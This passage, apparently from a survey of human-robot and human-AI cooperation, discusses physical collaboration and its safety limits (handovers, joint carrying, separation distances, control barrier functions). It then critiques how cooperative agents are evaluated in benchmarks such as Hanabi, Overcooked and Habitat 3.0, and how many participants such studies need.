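Several of these remedies can make another failure worse. A limit on repetition could stop a system from repeating a warning that someone missed, and fewer alerts may leave a person more dependent on each one. Prediction didn't fully solve the problem of late advice. In Flood, players' positive ratings of Socratic's timing did not outnumber the negative ones, and one participant reported wasting moves because a suggestion came late.

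Over-reliance is the hardest failure to detect because nothing looks wrong while the agent is right. Seo and colleagues leave the question of how to build the right amount of trust in an AI coach to future work. To test for over-reliance, a builder could stage an exercise in which the supply cart names the wrong drawer a few times, or stays silent about a known fault, and record how long the team takes to notice.

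The builder also needs to know what would have happened without a message. Agents tend to speak when things are going badly, and things often improve from there anyway, so comparing before and after makes the advice look more effective than it is. A better test is to have the software withhold a random half of its messages during exercises with a manikin. For requests for help, the builder could then compare how long the robot takes to recover alone and with help, and measure how much of the nurse's work each request sent interrupts.

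## Working in the same physical space

A robot's mistakes can injure people and cause permanent damage. Cooks who collide in Overcooked lose only a moment, and the next game starts afresh, but a robot arm can injure a nurse's hand or break a vial before its software registers the error. The robot also senses less than a simulated cook does. A person's back can hide the hand reaching for a tool, and force readings can't distinguish a partner's tug from a bump against a door frame. The robot has little time to resolve these uncertainties, because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

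Three everyday tasks involve these difficulties in different ways:

| | Passing an object | Carrying a load together | Moving through a busy corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Agree that a handover is coming, bring the object within reach, shift the weight, let go | Grip, lift together, settle on a direction and pace, turn, lower together | Notice the other person, predict their path, choose a side, pass |
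| Signals people rely on | Gaze, an open hand, a pull on the object | Pushes and pulls through the load, its tilt, a few words | Walking direction, gaze, changes of pace |
| Usual failures | Letting go too early or too late, or offering the sharp end | Pulling in different directions, one end sagging, getting stuck in a corner | Both stepping to the same side, or the robot stopping in the way |

### Passing an object

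The hardest moment in a handover is the release. A simple rule is for the robot to let go once its wrist sensor shows that the person is carrying most of the weight. For example, a half-kilogram instrument weighs about 4.9 newtons, so a robot that waits until the person carries 80% of the weight lets go when its own share falls below 1 newton.

If the person only knocks the instrument upwards, the reading also falls briefly, and the robot drops the instrument. Requiring the reading to stay low for a fifth of a second prevents this, but then the robot seems to hold on, and the person pulls harder.

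The robot could learn the threshold, the delay, or where to hold out the object from recordings of people passing things to each other, or from receivers' ratings. The builder can still set the outer limits manually, so that the robot never learns to release a scalpel that nobody is holding.

### Carrying a load together

Two people carrying a table sense each other's intentions through it. The survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) calls it a critical challenge to make robots anticipate their partner in such tasks rather than only react.

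A common way to react is *admittance control*, which turns a measured force F into a velocity v:

v ← v + (F − Dv) Δt / M.

M and D are the virtual mass and friction, which the builder chooses, and Δt is the time between updates. With D = 25, a steady reading of 10 newtons makes the robot settle at 10/25 = 0.4 metres per second. The robot moves easily when pushed, but the person has to push for every movement.

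Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, add a prediction of how the load will move. Their network, PROACT, learned from 31 pairs of people carrying a 27-kilogram object between them, as they would a stretcher. It uses the last three seconds of the load's motion and the planned route to predict the next second of motion. The robot starts to move as predicted, and admittance control adds movement in response to the person's pushes, so the person can still redirect it.

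Six members of the researchers' own group, all new to the system, each carried a box with the robot 18 times around tight corners.

| Controller | Trips completed | Average time | Average force | Work exchanged at the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admittance control only | 36 of 36 | 20.1 s | 13.4 N | 115 J |
| With a hand-designed planner | 35 of 36 | 18.8 s | 9.3 N | 59 J |
| With PROACT | 35 of 36 | 17.5 s | 8.2 N | 47 J |

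The purely reactive robot tended to get stuck in corners, and the person had to work it free. Giving the robot a route to follow, using a hand-designed planner, achieved 82% of the saving in work, and predicting how people carry things added the rest. The two active controllers also accelerated harder than the reactive one, and in both failed trips the load began to oscillate before the suction gripper lost its hold. The box weighed only 3.75 kilograms, and nobody asked the users what they thought of the robot.

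Joint carrying is harder for humanoids because they have to keep their balance while someone pulls on them. *Cognition to Control* (2026) traces the field from robots that calculated whole-body movements to recent ones that learn when to follow and when to lead.

*COLA* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid robot, which uses no cameras or force sensors, to carry a load with a person. When the person pulls on the load, the robot's joints shift slightly from the positions its motors were commanded to reach, and the policy treats these offsets as a measure of force. The robot first learned to walk and hold its arms in place. A teacher policy then learned to carry, using the load's exact position and speed from the simulator. Finally, a student policy learned to imitate the teacher using only joint and balance readings.

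The robot follows a pull on its hand but resists a push on its torso, which is sensible because a partner steers by applying force to the load. In simulation, it started to follow only above 15 newtons and used weaker forces as cues for balance. A version that also received a command for where to go needed an average of 12.3 newtons from its partner, instead of 14.6. As with PROACT, giving the robot a destination made it easier to work with.

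There is little evidence from people. The real robot helped carry an 8-kilogram box and an 11-kilogram stretcher, but the 23 participants in the user study only watched videos of it. They rated its smoothness at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for a simpler policy. The claimed reduction in human effort, 24.7% in the abstract and 31.47% in the introduction, comes from simulation, where a moving block represented the person.

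*WT-UMI* (2026) uses touch sensors on the robot's body instead. When a humanoid holds a beam against its chest and forearms, the pattern of pressure changes as the partner pushes or pulls. To record examples, one person wore the sensors and took the robot's role while a partner carried the other end. They made 56 recordings with a beam and 45 with a table, each about 15 seconds long.

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, trained a humanoid to move a simulated patient from a bed to a wheelchair. A baseline policy that was rewarded for bringing the patient closer to the chair often threw them. On the longer route, only one of five training runs succeeded. In two others the robot flung the patient overhead, and in another it carried the patient upside down by the ankles. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded progress only while chosen points on the robot stayed close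 to chosen points on the patient's body.

The real robot then moved a 15-kilogram mannequin without help. It replayed movements worked out in simulation and did not adjust them to how the mannequin moved, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how the robot would handle a patient who flinches. The robot can lift about 35 kilograms at most, which is less than nearly all adults weigh.

### HALO: training both partners together

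The simulated partner in COLA followed random movement commands and did not learn. *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HALO, a method that replaces such partners with a second simulated humanoid that also learns. Training adjusts the weights of both policies to maximise J, the team's expected return. The shared reward is mostly for moving the load along a planned path.

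When two policies learn at once, each treats the other as fixed although it is changing, and they can chase each other in circles. HALO compares two directions of change. One, u_ind, combines the changes that each player would make alone. The other, u_team, is the change that raises the team's return fastest. Their disagreement is

V = ½ ‖u_ind − u_team‖²,

and every update d has to satisfy the stability condition

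⟨∇V, d⟩ ≤ −σV.

Each training step must reduce the disagreement, and faster when it is large. The constant σ sets the required rate. HALO picks the permitted update closest to the players' preferred update.

Suppose each policy has one weight, the players want to change the weights by (2, 1), and the gradient of V is (1, −1). Their update would increase the disagreement at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If the condition requires it to decrease at a rate of 1, the closest permitted update is (1, 2), which changes the disagreement at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1.

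This condition applies during training and doesn't limit how hard the trained robot pushes. Two policies can also agree on a mediocre routine. It is also unclear what the disagreement measures. When players share one reward, the best small change to one policy, with the other held fixed, is the same as that policy's part of the best joint change. Exact calculations would therefore show no disagreement, so HALO may mainly be correcting errors in the players' estimates. The paper also argues that a person and a robot can't share policy weights, yet its appendix describes a shared-parameter implementation.

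In simulation, the pairs pushed objects through openings, carried loads through narrow passages and handled a long board. HALO succeeded in 86.0% of attempts, compared with 82.1% for PCGrad and 77.1% for the weakest of the other methods. PCGrad removes conflicting parts of the players' updates.

A real person then worked with a real humanoid robot, five times for each method on each task. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, but none of them were involved in training.

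| Task | Trained with a scripted partner | PCGrad | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 74.2 s | 65.2 s | 61.7 s |
| Carrying through narrow passages | 101.6 s, dropped in 3 of 5 | 81.5 s, no drops | 76.2 s, no drops |
| Long board, with the person halting unexpectedly | Dropped every time | 86.9 s, dropped once | 85.6 s, dropped once |

Five trials are too few to separate HALO from PCGrad. The gap is larger between these two methods, which trained with a learning partner, and the one that trained with a scripted partner. This suggests that practising with a partner that responds matters more than the stability condition. However, the robot trained with the scripted partner also received a cruder description of its partner, which may explain part of the gap. All the robots relied on motion-capture cameras, which a warehouse or hospital ward is unlikely to have.

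### Limits on distance, speed and force

None of these policies guarantees that the robot won't hit anyone, so builders put a separate safety layer beneath the policy. The layer checks each command and slows, changes or blocks it if necessary.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The Robot Report explains that the revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on collaborative robots. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists the three types of collaboration the revised standard covers: guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force.

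The standard would not cover the hospital supply cart, because the first part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical and healthcare robots and the second part excludes medical and healthcare uses. The builder can still use the standard's calculations.

Separation monitoring requires the robot to be able to stop before a person reaches it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the formulas now stand in a normative annex, which makes them part of the requirements. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the protective distance:

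S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time. S_s is how far the robot travels while stopping. C allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 to stop, travels 0.075 metres while stopping, and needs 0.2 metres for the three allowances together:

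- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m while reacting and 0.075 m while stopping.
- With the allowance of 0.2 m, the total is 0.965 m, or about 0.97 m.

Two thirds of the distance comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner. At half the speed with the same braking, it stops in 0.15 seconds, and the distance falls to about 0.64 metres.

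A robot can slow gradually as a person approaches the distance at which it must stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a second, outer boundary where slowing begins. If that boundary is at 1.97 metres, a person 1.47 metres away is halfway between it and the stopping distance, and the robot moves at half speed.

At 0.97 metres, most people can't comfortably take an object from the robot's hand. Under separation monitoring, the robot therefore has to stand still during a handover. If it is to move while someone touches it, the builder needs force limits. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that a limit on contact force becomes a limit on speed. If the body part acts like a spring, equating the energy of the impact with the energy the spring can absorb gives

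v_max = F_max / √(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

F_max is the highest allowed force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For example, with a force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, a robot of 5 kilograms and a hand of 0.6 kilograms, the robot may move at up to 0.70 metres per second. If the hand is against a table, it can't move away, so it acts as if it had an enormous mass, and the limit drops to 0.23 metres per second. The safe speed is even lower if the motor keeps pushing after the impact.

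### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* gives each state x a number B(x) that is zero or positive only where the state is safe. The safety layer allows a command only if it keeps

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the robot is to danger, the more slowly it may approach. Suppose B is the distance to a person minus 0.7 metres, and α(B) = B. At 1.7 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second, at 1.2 metres it may approach at 0.5, and at 0.7 it may not come closer. If the policy asks for 0.8 at 1.2 metres, the layer reduces the command to 0.5. A real robot can't brake instantly, so a usable function also has to take speed into account.

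*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary separation filters halt robots unnecessarily because they assume people keep a constant speed. Its control barrier function uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot during a worst-case stop. In tests of two versions on an industrial arm, the arm strayed 63% less from its planned path with the better version than with the other.

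In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) learned barrier functions from data for wheeled robots. They recorded about ten minutes of driving for each type of robot and 30 minutes of two people walking. They then overlaid the recordings in software, so nobody had to stage a near miss, and labelled a moment unsafe if the robot and the walker would have come within 0.7 metres of each other.

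While driving, the robot evaluates a short list of combinations of speed and turning rate (28 when its top speed is 1 metre per second). It predicts where each would lead, discards any that are unsafe according to the barrier function, and chooses the remaining one that is best for reaching its goal.

The researchers ran each test setting ten times, with up to three robots and two walking people, and report no collisions. Robots with a top speed of 1 metre per second averaged between 0.90 and 0.99 metres per second. The closest distances in the tables are all 0.71 metres or more, although in the conclusion the researchers claim a safe distance only in "nearly all" scenarios.

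The trials were staged with imaginary packages, and motion-capture cameras supplied everyone's positions, whereas a real warehouse has blind corners. The mathematical guarantee also requires an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, but a function learned from 40 minutes of recordings can be wrong in situations the recordings don't contain. And 0.7 metres is less than the 0.97 metres calculated above for a robot moving at only 0.5 metres per second. The trials therefore don't show that a robot could have stopped in time if a passer-by had turned and walked straight into its path.

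### Moving among people

A robot can make people uneasy without touching them. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the distance people want depends on the robot's speed and on the situation, so no single distance is right. One way to account for speed is to use the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. A robot 1.5 metres away would reach a person in three seconds at 0.5 metres per second, but in one second at 1.5 metres per second.

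People also need to be able to predict the robot's movements. If it keeps making small corrections to follow the shortest path, the person ahead can't tell which side it will pass on. Moving to one side early makes this clear, though it lengthens the path slightly. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's trials of joint carrying, trips took 7% less time when the robot started behind the person than when it started ahead, possibly because people were less unsure of where it was going.

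Benchmarks for social navigation typically measure whether a robot arrives, how long it takes, how far it detours, and how often it collides or comes too close. Some, such as SocNavBench, replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians. The paths are realistic, but the pedestrians never react to the robot, so it gains nothing by signalling its intentions. Simulators such as HuNavSim include people who react, but only in ways a programmer chose. Neither kind can measure comfort directly, so builders have to ask real people about it.

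Farrell and colleagues' warehouse trials allow a rough estimate of how much time caution adds. We can calculate the time robots spent moving by dividing path length by average speed. For four robots with a top speed of 1 metre per second, this time rose by 14%, from 27 to 31 seconds, when two people were walking about. For two robots with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, it rose by 23%. These figures exclude time spent waiting at junctions.

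In a busier place, the wait can grow very quickly. Suppose people pass a doorway at random, one every 2.5 seconds on average, and the cart enters only when it can foresee a clear gap. If it needs a six-second gap, it waits about 19 seconds on average. If a cautious engineer doubles the required gap to 12 seconds, the average wait rises to nearly five minutes. While the cart waits in the corridor, people have to walk round it and a stretcher may not get past. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem.

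The calculation assumes that nobody makes room, but people often let a cart through if they can see where it is going. The cart can therefore edge forward, signal its direction and stop if nobody yields. The protective distance has to stay fixed while it does this, but the builder can reduce the extra margin for politeness. A hospital could set that margin by recording how long the cart and people each wait for the other.

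## Testing whether an agent cooperates with people

The builder of the supply cart can test it with four kinds of partner: unfamiliar agents, human proxies, people in a simulator, and people in the place where the cart will work. Each kind is more realistic than the one before and usually more expensive to test with. The cheaper tests are useful mainly for rejecting bad agents.

### Four kinds of test partner

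| Partner | What a good result shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents it never trained with | It doesn't rely on a private convention | The agents may share habits that people lack |
| Human proxies | It copes with the habits in the recordings | The recordings may leave out whole groups of people, and a proxy doesn't get annoyed or give up |
| People in a simulator | People can do this task with it for the length of the test | Nobody gets hurt, carries anything heavy or has other patients waiting |
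| People in the real setting | It helps this team in this place | The benefit may fade, or not carry over to another ward |

Tests with other agents can save a lot of time, because an agent that does very badly in them doesn't need a test with people. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), for example, learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

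Tests in the real setting usually begin with staged exercises, such as treating a manikin. The hospital could then use the cart on a working ward in randomly chosen weeks and compare how long requested items take to arrive with and without it. If it only compared the months before and after the cart's arrival, a change in staffing could look like an effect of the cart. If it gave carts to two wards and none to two others, its sample size would be four wards, however many nurses worked on them.

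### What the benchmarks test

A benchmark fixes the task, the partners and the scoring so that different groups can compare their agents. Most benchmarks cover only one or two of the four kinds of partner.

Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, is a common test because its players depend heavily on each other. In the two-player game, the team builds five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding earns a token back. Because hints are scarce, players also use them to suggest actions. The game ends after three wrongly played cards. Some researchers then score the game as zero and others keep the points earned so far, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

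Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer human proxies as standard Hanabi partners. They cloned players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on an online site. Because clones cope badly with unfamiliar situations, they then improved them by self-play, minimising

(1 − λ) L_RL + λ D(clone ‖ proxy).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the proxy plays better. D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and λ sets the weight on D. Without D, the proxy could drift towards a private code.

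The researchers keep the four proxies, two for each version of the game, on their own server so nobody can train with them. Entrants may use 3,079 released games. They register an experiment in advance, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the proxies. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts people's moves.

To check that the proxies still play like people, Dizdarević and colleagues measure how well the proxies play with the clones, how well they predict recorded moves, and whether they use hints in similar ways. These checks use recordings and clones rather than live games with people. The recorded players are skilled and share a collection of conventions from one online community. The released two-player games average 23.4 out of 25, and none scored below 13. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach,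 which may also explain why struggling teams are missing. An agent could therefore do well in this challenge and still play very badly with a beginner. A thousand games give a precise average, but in the two-player version they involve only two partners.

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) tests cooperation between robots and people with simulated bodies in simulated houses. In one task, a four-legged robot has to find a person and follow them at a distance of one to two metres. In the other, the robot and the person tidy away two objects. Either a program or a real person using a keyboard or virtual-reality headset can control the simulated person. Collisions count here, unlike in Overcooked. In the person-following task, a learned robot and a hand-programmed one with a map both collided with the simulated person in about half of the trials.

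Two benchmarks build on Overcooked. OvercookedV2, described earlier, adds hidden information and randomness. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, from 2024, tests agents with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar kitchens.

| Benchmark | Partners in the test | Main difficulty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OvercookedV2 | Agents from other training runs | Acting on information that only one cook has | Human habits |
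| Overcooked Generalisation Challenge | Unfamiliar agents | A new kitchen and a new partner at once | Human habits |
| Hanabi coordination challenge | Proxies of experienced players | Working out what a hint implies | Beginners, time pressure and movement |
| Habitat 3.0 | Simulated people, or real people controlling a character | Dividing up work and keeping out of the way | Physical force and conversation |

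Of the four tests, Habitat 3.0 most closely resembles the supply cart moving through a corridor, and Hanabi most closely resembles the cart interpreting a nurse's half-finished request. None of the four includes an emergency.

### One onion across a counter

All of these benchmarks rely heavily on scores, which can be high even when the person does most of the work. Biswas and colleagues instead count constructive interdependencies, the useful exchanges defined earlier, by following each object through the record of a game.

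Suppose a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the counter at step 40. The method counts this as an offer. There are several ways the game could continue:

- The agent picks up the onion at step 46 and puts it in a pot, and the team serves the soup. This counts as one constructive interdependence.
- The agent picks up the onion and puts it back, and the person takes it again. This counts as non-constructive.
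- The agent walks past and fetches its own onion from the dispenser. The offer goes unused.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. The other 31 each played 16 short games with different agents trained by fictitious co-play, MEP, HSP or COLE, another method that uses a partner population. Cooperation was optional in one kitchen, Counter Circuit, and required in the other, Forced Coordination.

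| Agent | Score, optional | Constructive, optional | Offers unused, optional | Score, required | Constructive, required | Offers unused, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required, but only 0.19 where it was optional. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share about 66% of their variation in the first case and 4% in the second.

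The high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because in Forced Coordination the new measure is mostly another way of counting soups. Every soup in that kitchen requires four items, three onions and a dish, to cross the counter. At 20 points a soup, the averages in the table come to between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents.

The low correlation is more informative because it shows that a team can score well in the optional kitchen with hardly any passing. When the agents played with copies of themselves there, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's games averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP's only 1.8.

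HSP may still be a good partner. Two cooks who each make three soups without getting in each other's way have zero interdependence, and some people would prefer to work like that. The method also can't distinguish an offer from an onion that someone put down to free their hands, so the agents may have ignored fewer real offers than the table suggests.

A test with a scripted partner avoided this uncertainty because the researchers knew what the partner intended. The partner kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. The HSP and fictitious co-play agents used none of them and scored zero. MEP averaged 0.83 constructive interdependencies, compared with 6.59 when both cooks followed the plan. (The paper's text gives 1.83 for MEP, but its table gives 0.83.) These agents failed to recognise a simple plan that depended on them.

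People rated the agents more favorably than these counts would suggest. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 3.33 that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together and 3.31 that it had tried to work with them. Both averages were significantly above the neutral 3, but the tests treated 169 ratings as independent when at most 31 people gave them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Some participants may also have wanted to work alone and been content with a partner that did the same.

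In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added the count of constructive interdependencies to the training reward. The agents learned to cooperate more by this measure and earned about as much as before. The results come only from training, so we don't yet know whether people would notice an improvement. Testing such an agent would also require a different measure, because it might have learned to raise the count by passing onions it could have carried faster itself.

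### A good score with a partner people dislike

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared a learned partner with one that followed hand-written rules. The learned agent used other-play and had the best published cross-play score at the time. SmartBot, the rule-based agent, was the best player of its kind. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The researchers varied which agent came first. The highest scorer won an extra $50, so people had a reason to care about points.

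The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), but all 29 people preferred SmartBot, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked. Participants found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well. One got a headache from the stress. Another called SmartBot dumb but workable, and said the learned agent knew the rules but didn't play like a teammate. Most participants rated themselves as experts, and experts gave up on the learned agent more often.

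After each game, people rated how well the team had played. These ratings correlated only weakly with the score, at about 0.28, which means the score accounted for about 8% of the variation in them. People's ratings of the agent's own play had no significant correlation with the score.

This test covered only one learned agent, so it doesn't show how people respond to learned partners in general. The same laboratory later tested eight agents with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). The team's final score again predicted people's preferences only weakly. Better predictors included the variety of an agent's actions, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made moves that looked plainly right or wrong, such as discarding a card that its information showed was playable. Researchers can measure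 all of these predictors without human participants.

The results also show that tests with other agents can mislead. With unrelated AI partners, the other-play agent averaged 16.4 points and SmartBot 10.4, although people had preferred SmartBot in the earlier study. Most of those partners were learned agents, which may have favoured other-play. Counting bad moves can mislead too. An agent that moved at random almost never played a card it knew to be unplayable, probably because it lost too early to learn much about its cards. Ratings from 241 people can be quite precise for each agent, but any conclusion about what makes an agent likeable is based on a comparison of only eight agents.

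### Scores, trust, workload and fluency

Suppose two carts each deliver ten kits an hour. One parks out of the way, while the nurse has to push the other aside after every delivery, which takes 15 seconds. The delivery counts are identical, but the second cart costs the nurse two and a half minutes an hour. To notice this, the builder has to measure more than deliveries:

| Measure | Common method | How it can mislead |
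|---|---|---|
| Task score | Points, deliveries or completion time | The person may be doing the agent's share |
| Trust | A questionnaire, or how often people check the agent's work | High trust is dangerous if the agent is often wrong |
| Workload | NASA-TLX, in which people rate six aspects of a task, including its mental and physical demands | Less walking can hide more planning in the total |
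| Fluency | Idle time, delays and overlap of action, or people's ratings | An agent can keep busy without being useful |
| Situation awareness | Pausing the task to ask what is happening and what will happen next | The pauses interrupt the work |

Disagreement between these measures often points to the problem. A high score with a heavy workload suggests that people are making up for the agent's failings. A smooth, pleasant session with a low score may mean that the agent always gives way, even when its own plan is better. High trust with poor situation awareness is the worst combination for a hospital, because staff may have stopped checking the cart.

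Questionnaires need testing as well. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two rating scales for teamwork with AI, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two agents. The rounds with a person are a useful comparison because Hanabi can be frustrating with any unfamiliar partner, and without them a researcher might blame the agent for the difficulty of the game.

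### How well stand-ins predict people

Puig and colleagues tested two robot policies in the tidying task, first with ten simulated partners and then with 30 people. One policy had trained with a single learned partner, and the other with three scripted partners, which moved one or both of the objects. They measured efficiency relative to a person working alone, so 200% would mean finishing in half the time.

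| | One training partner | Three training partners |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with simulated partners | 51% | 72% |
| Efficiency with simulated partners | 106% | 102% |
| Tasks completed with people | 100% | 100% |
| Efficiency with people | 134% | 123% |
| Robot's share of the work with people | 36% | 44% |

Puig and colleagues point out that the two policies ranked in the same order with simulated partners as with people, both for efficiency and for the robot's share of the work. But with only two policies, chance alone would produce the right order half the time. The policies' completion times with people did not differ significantly, and the simulated results for efficiency varied widely from partner to partner.

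The completion rates in simulation and with people agree much less well. In simulation, the policy with three training partners completed a far larger share of tasks than the other policy, so a builder choosing by that measure would have picked it. But people finished every task with either policy, because they worked out what the robot was doing, changed their plans and stepped aside. The simulated partners didn't do this, so both policies completed fewer tasks in simulation than with people. The gap may be especially large for an agent whose faults are easy to work around.

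Language models can also simulate the person. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,000 simulated conversations with an experiment involving 290 people. Some conversations were job negotiations, and others were transactions in which the AI might hide information. In the simulations, the user's personality and the AI's design had comparable influence on how the conversations went. With real people, the AI's design mattered much more than personality, especially whether the AI showed its reasoning. A team that relied on the simulations might therefore have adapted the agent to different personalities when it should have worked on transparency. The two sides in these conversations had partly conflicting goals, so the result may not apply to a nurse and a cart working toward the same goal.

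In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) describe software that simulates whole teams this way. They compared it with a rescue exercise that real teams had carried out, and also asked 12 users how realistic it seemed. The comparison with real teams matters far more when choosing between two agents, because a simulated team can sound convincing and still lead you to pick the wrong one.

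Even real people may behave differently in a simulator. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half did this in the real buildings, with people playing the hackers, and half in an on-screen copy that matched the floor plans, the robots' routes and each person's walking speed. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials.

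Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between people in the real buildings and people at the screen. In the final trial, people in the real buildings reported more physical demand (p < .001), while people at the screen reported more mental demand (p = .004). Overall workload was higher in the real buildings in that trial (p = .046), but the difference across all three trials was not significant.

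People also seemed to approach the task differently in real buildings than on screen. In the buildings, most stayed in the monitoring room and treated the robots as equipment, such as cameras or pagers. On screen, more of them patrolled, and they tended to call the robots assistants. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person belonged to, which may have influenced their judgment. Still, the difference matters to someone building a robot, because a cart tested on screen might learn to expect nurses who keep moving around, when nurses in a real hospital might walk less.

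### How many people a test needs

Dallas and colleagues conclude that people achieved identical outcomes in the two settings. A study with 14 people per group can't establish that.

Researchers often express a difference as an effect size, d, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation. Suppose each nurse fetches items with and without the cart. If the cart saves five seconds on average, with a standard deviation of ten seconds across nurses, then d = 5/10 = 0.5, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

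Studies typically aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. When everyone tries both conditions, the number of people needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 7.85 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 31.4 people, and a correction for small samples raises this to about 34. With separate groups, d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and each group needs about twice as many people, which is 64 per group or 128 in total.

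The same formula gives the smallest effect that a study is likely to find. With 14 people in each of two groups, d is about √(2 × 7.85 / 14) = 1.06, or 1.1 after the correction. This is a very large effect, so the study could easily have missed a medium one.

People's performance scores averaged 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 at the screen, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 standard deviations in favour of the real buildings to about 1.1 in favour of the screen, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a large advantage for people at the screen.

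To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference, in either direction, that they would consider unimportant. They then have to show that the whole confidence interval for the difference (usually a 90% interval) lies within those limits. If the limit is half a standard deviation, they need about 70 people per group for 80% power, even if the true difference is zero.

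Significant effects in small studies also tend to be overestimates. With 14 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.78 standard deviations to reach significance. The difference in overall workload in the final trial was 0.79, just above that threshold, so a larger study would probably show a smaller difference.

The Hanabi study with 29 people had more power because everyone played with both agents, but it could still have missed a score difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. It also contains a common mistake in comparing groups. Hanabi experience was significantly correlated with the score for SmartBot (0.25) but not for the learned agent (0.19), and Siu and colleagues conclude that experience mattered only with SmartBot. The two correlations are nearly the same, and only one happened to reach the significance threshold.

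Playing more games with each person makes that person's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of people tested. If 20 nurses each complete 50 deliveries, the sample is still 20 nurses. The number of trained agents also matters. Training is partly random, so testing one trained copy can't show how well the next will work.

### A checklist for claims of success

When a developer claims that an agent cooperates well with people, it's worth asking:

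- Did the agent work with people, or only with other agents and proxies? If it worked with proxies, whose behaviour did they imitate?
- Could the person have done the task alone? If so, how much better did the team do than that person? In the PARTNR household tests, people with a robot finished later than people by themselves.
- How did the same people do with a human partner, and with the strongest rival agent?
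- Who did the work? The agent's share, its idle time and the offers it ignored are more revealing than the team's score.
- Did the researchers measure workload and trust as well as the score, and do the results agree?
- Did the participants resemble the intended users? Students with a free hour are unlike nurses at the end of a night shift.
- How many people took part, and did the analysis treat repeated games by one person as if they came from different people?
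- How many trained copies of the agent did the researchers test, and in how many layouts?
- If they found no difference, how large a difference could they have missed?
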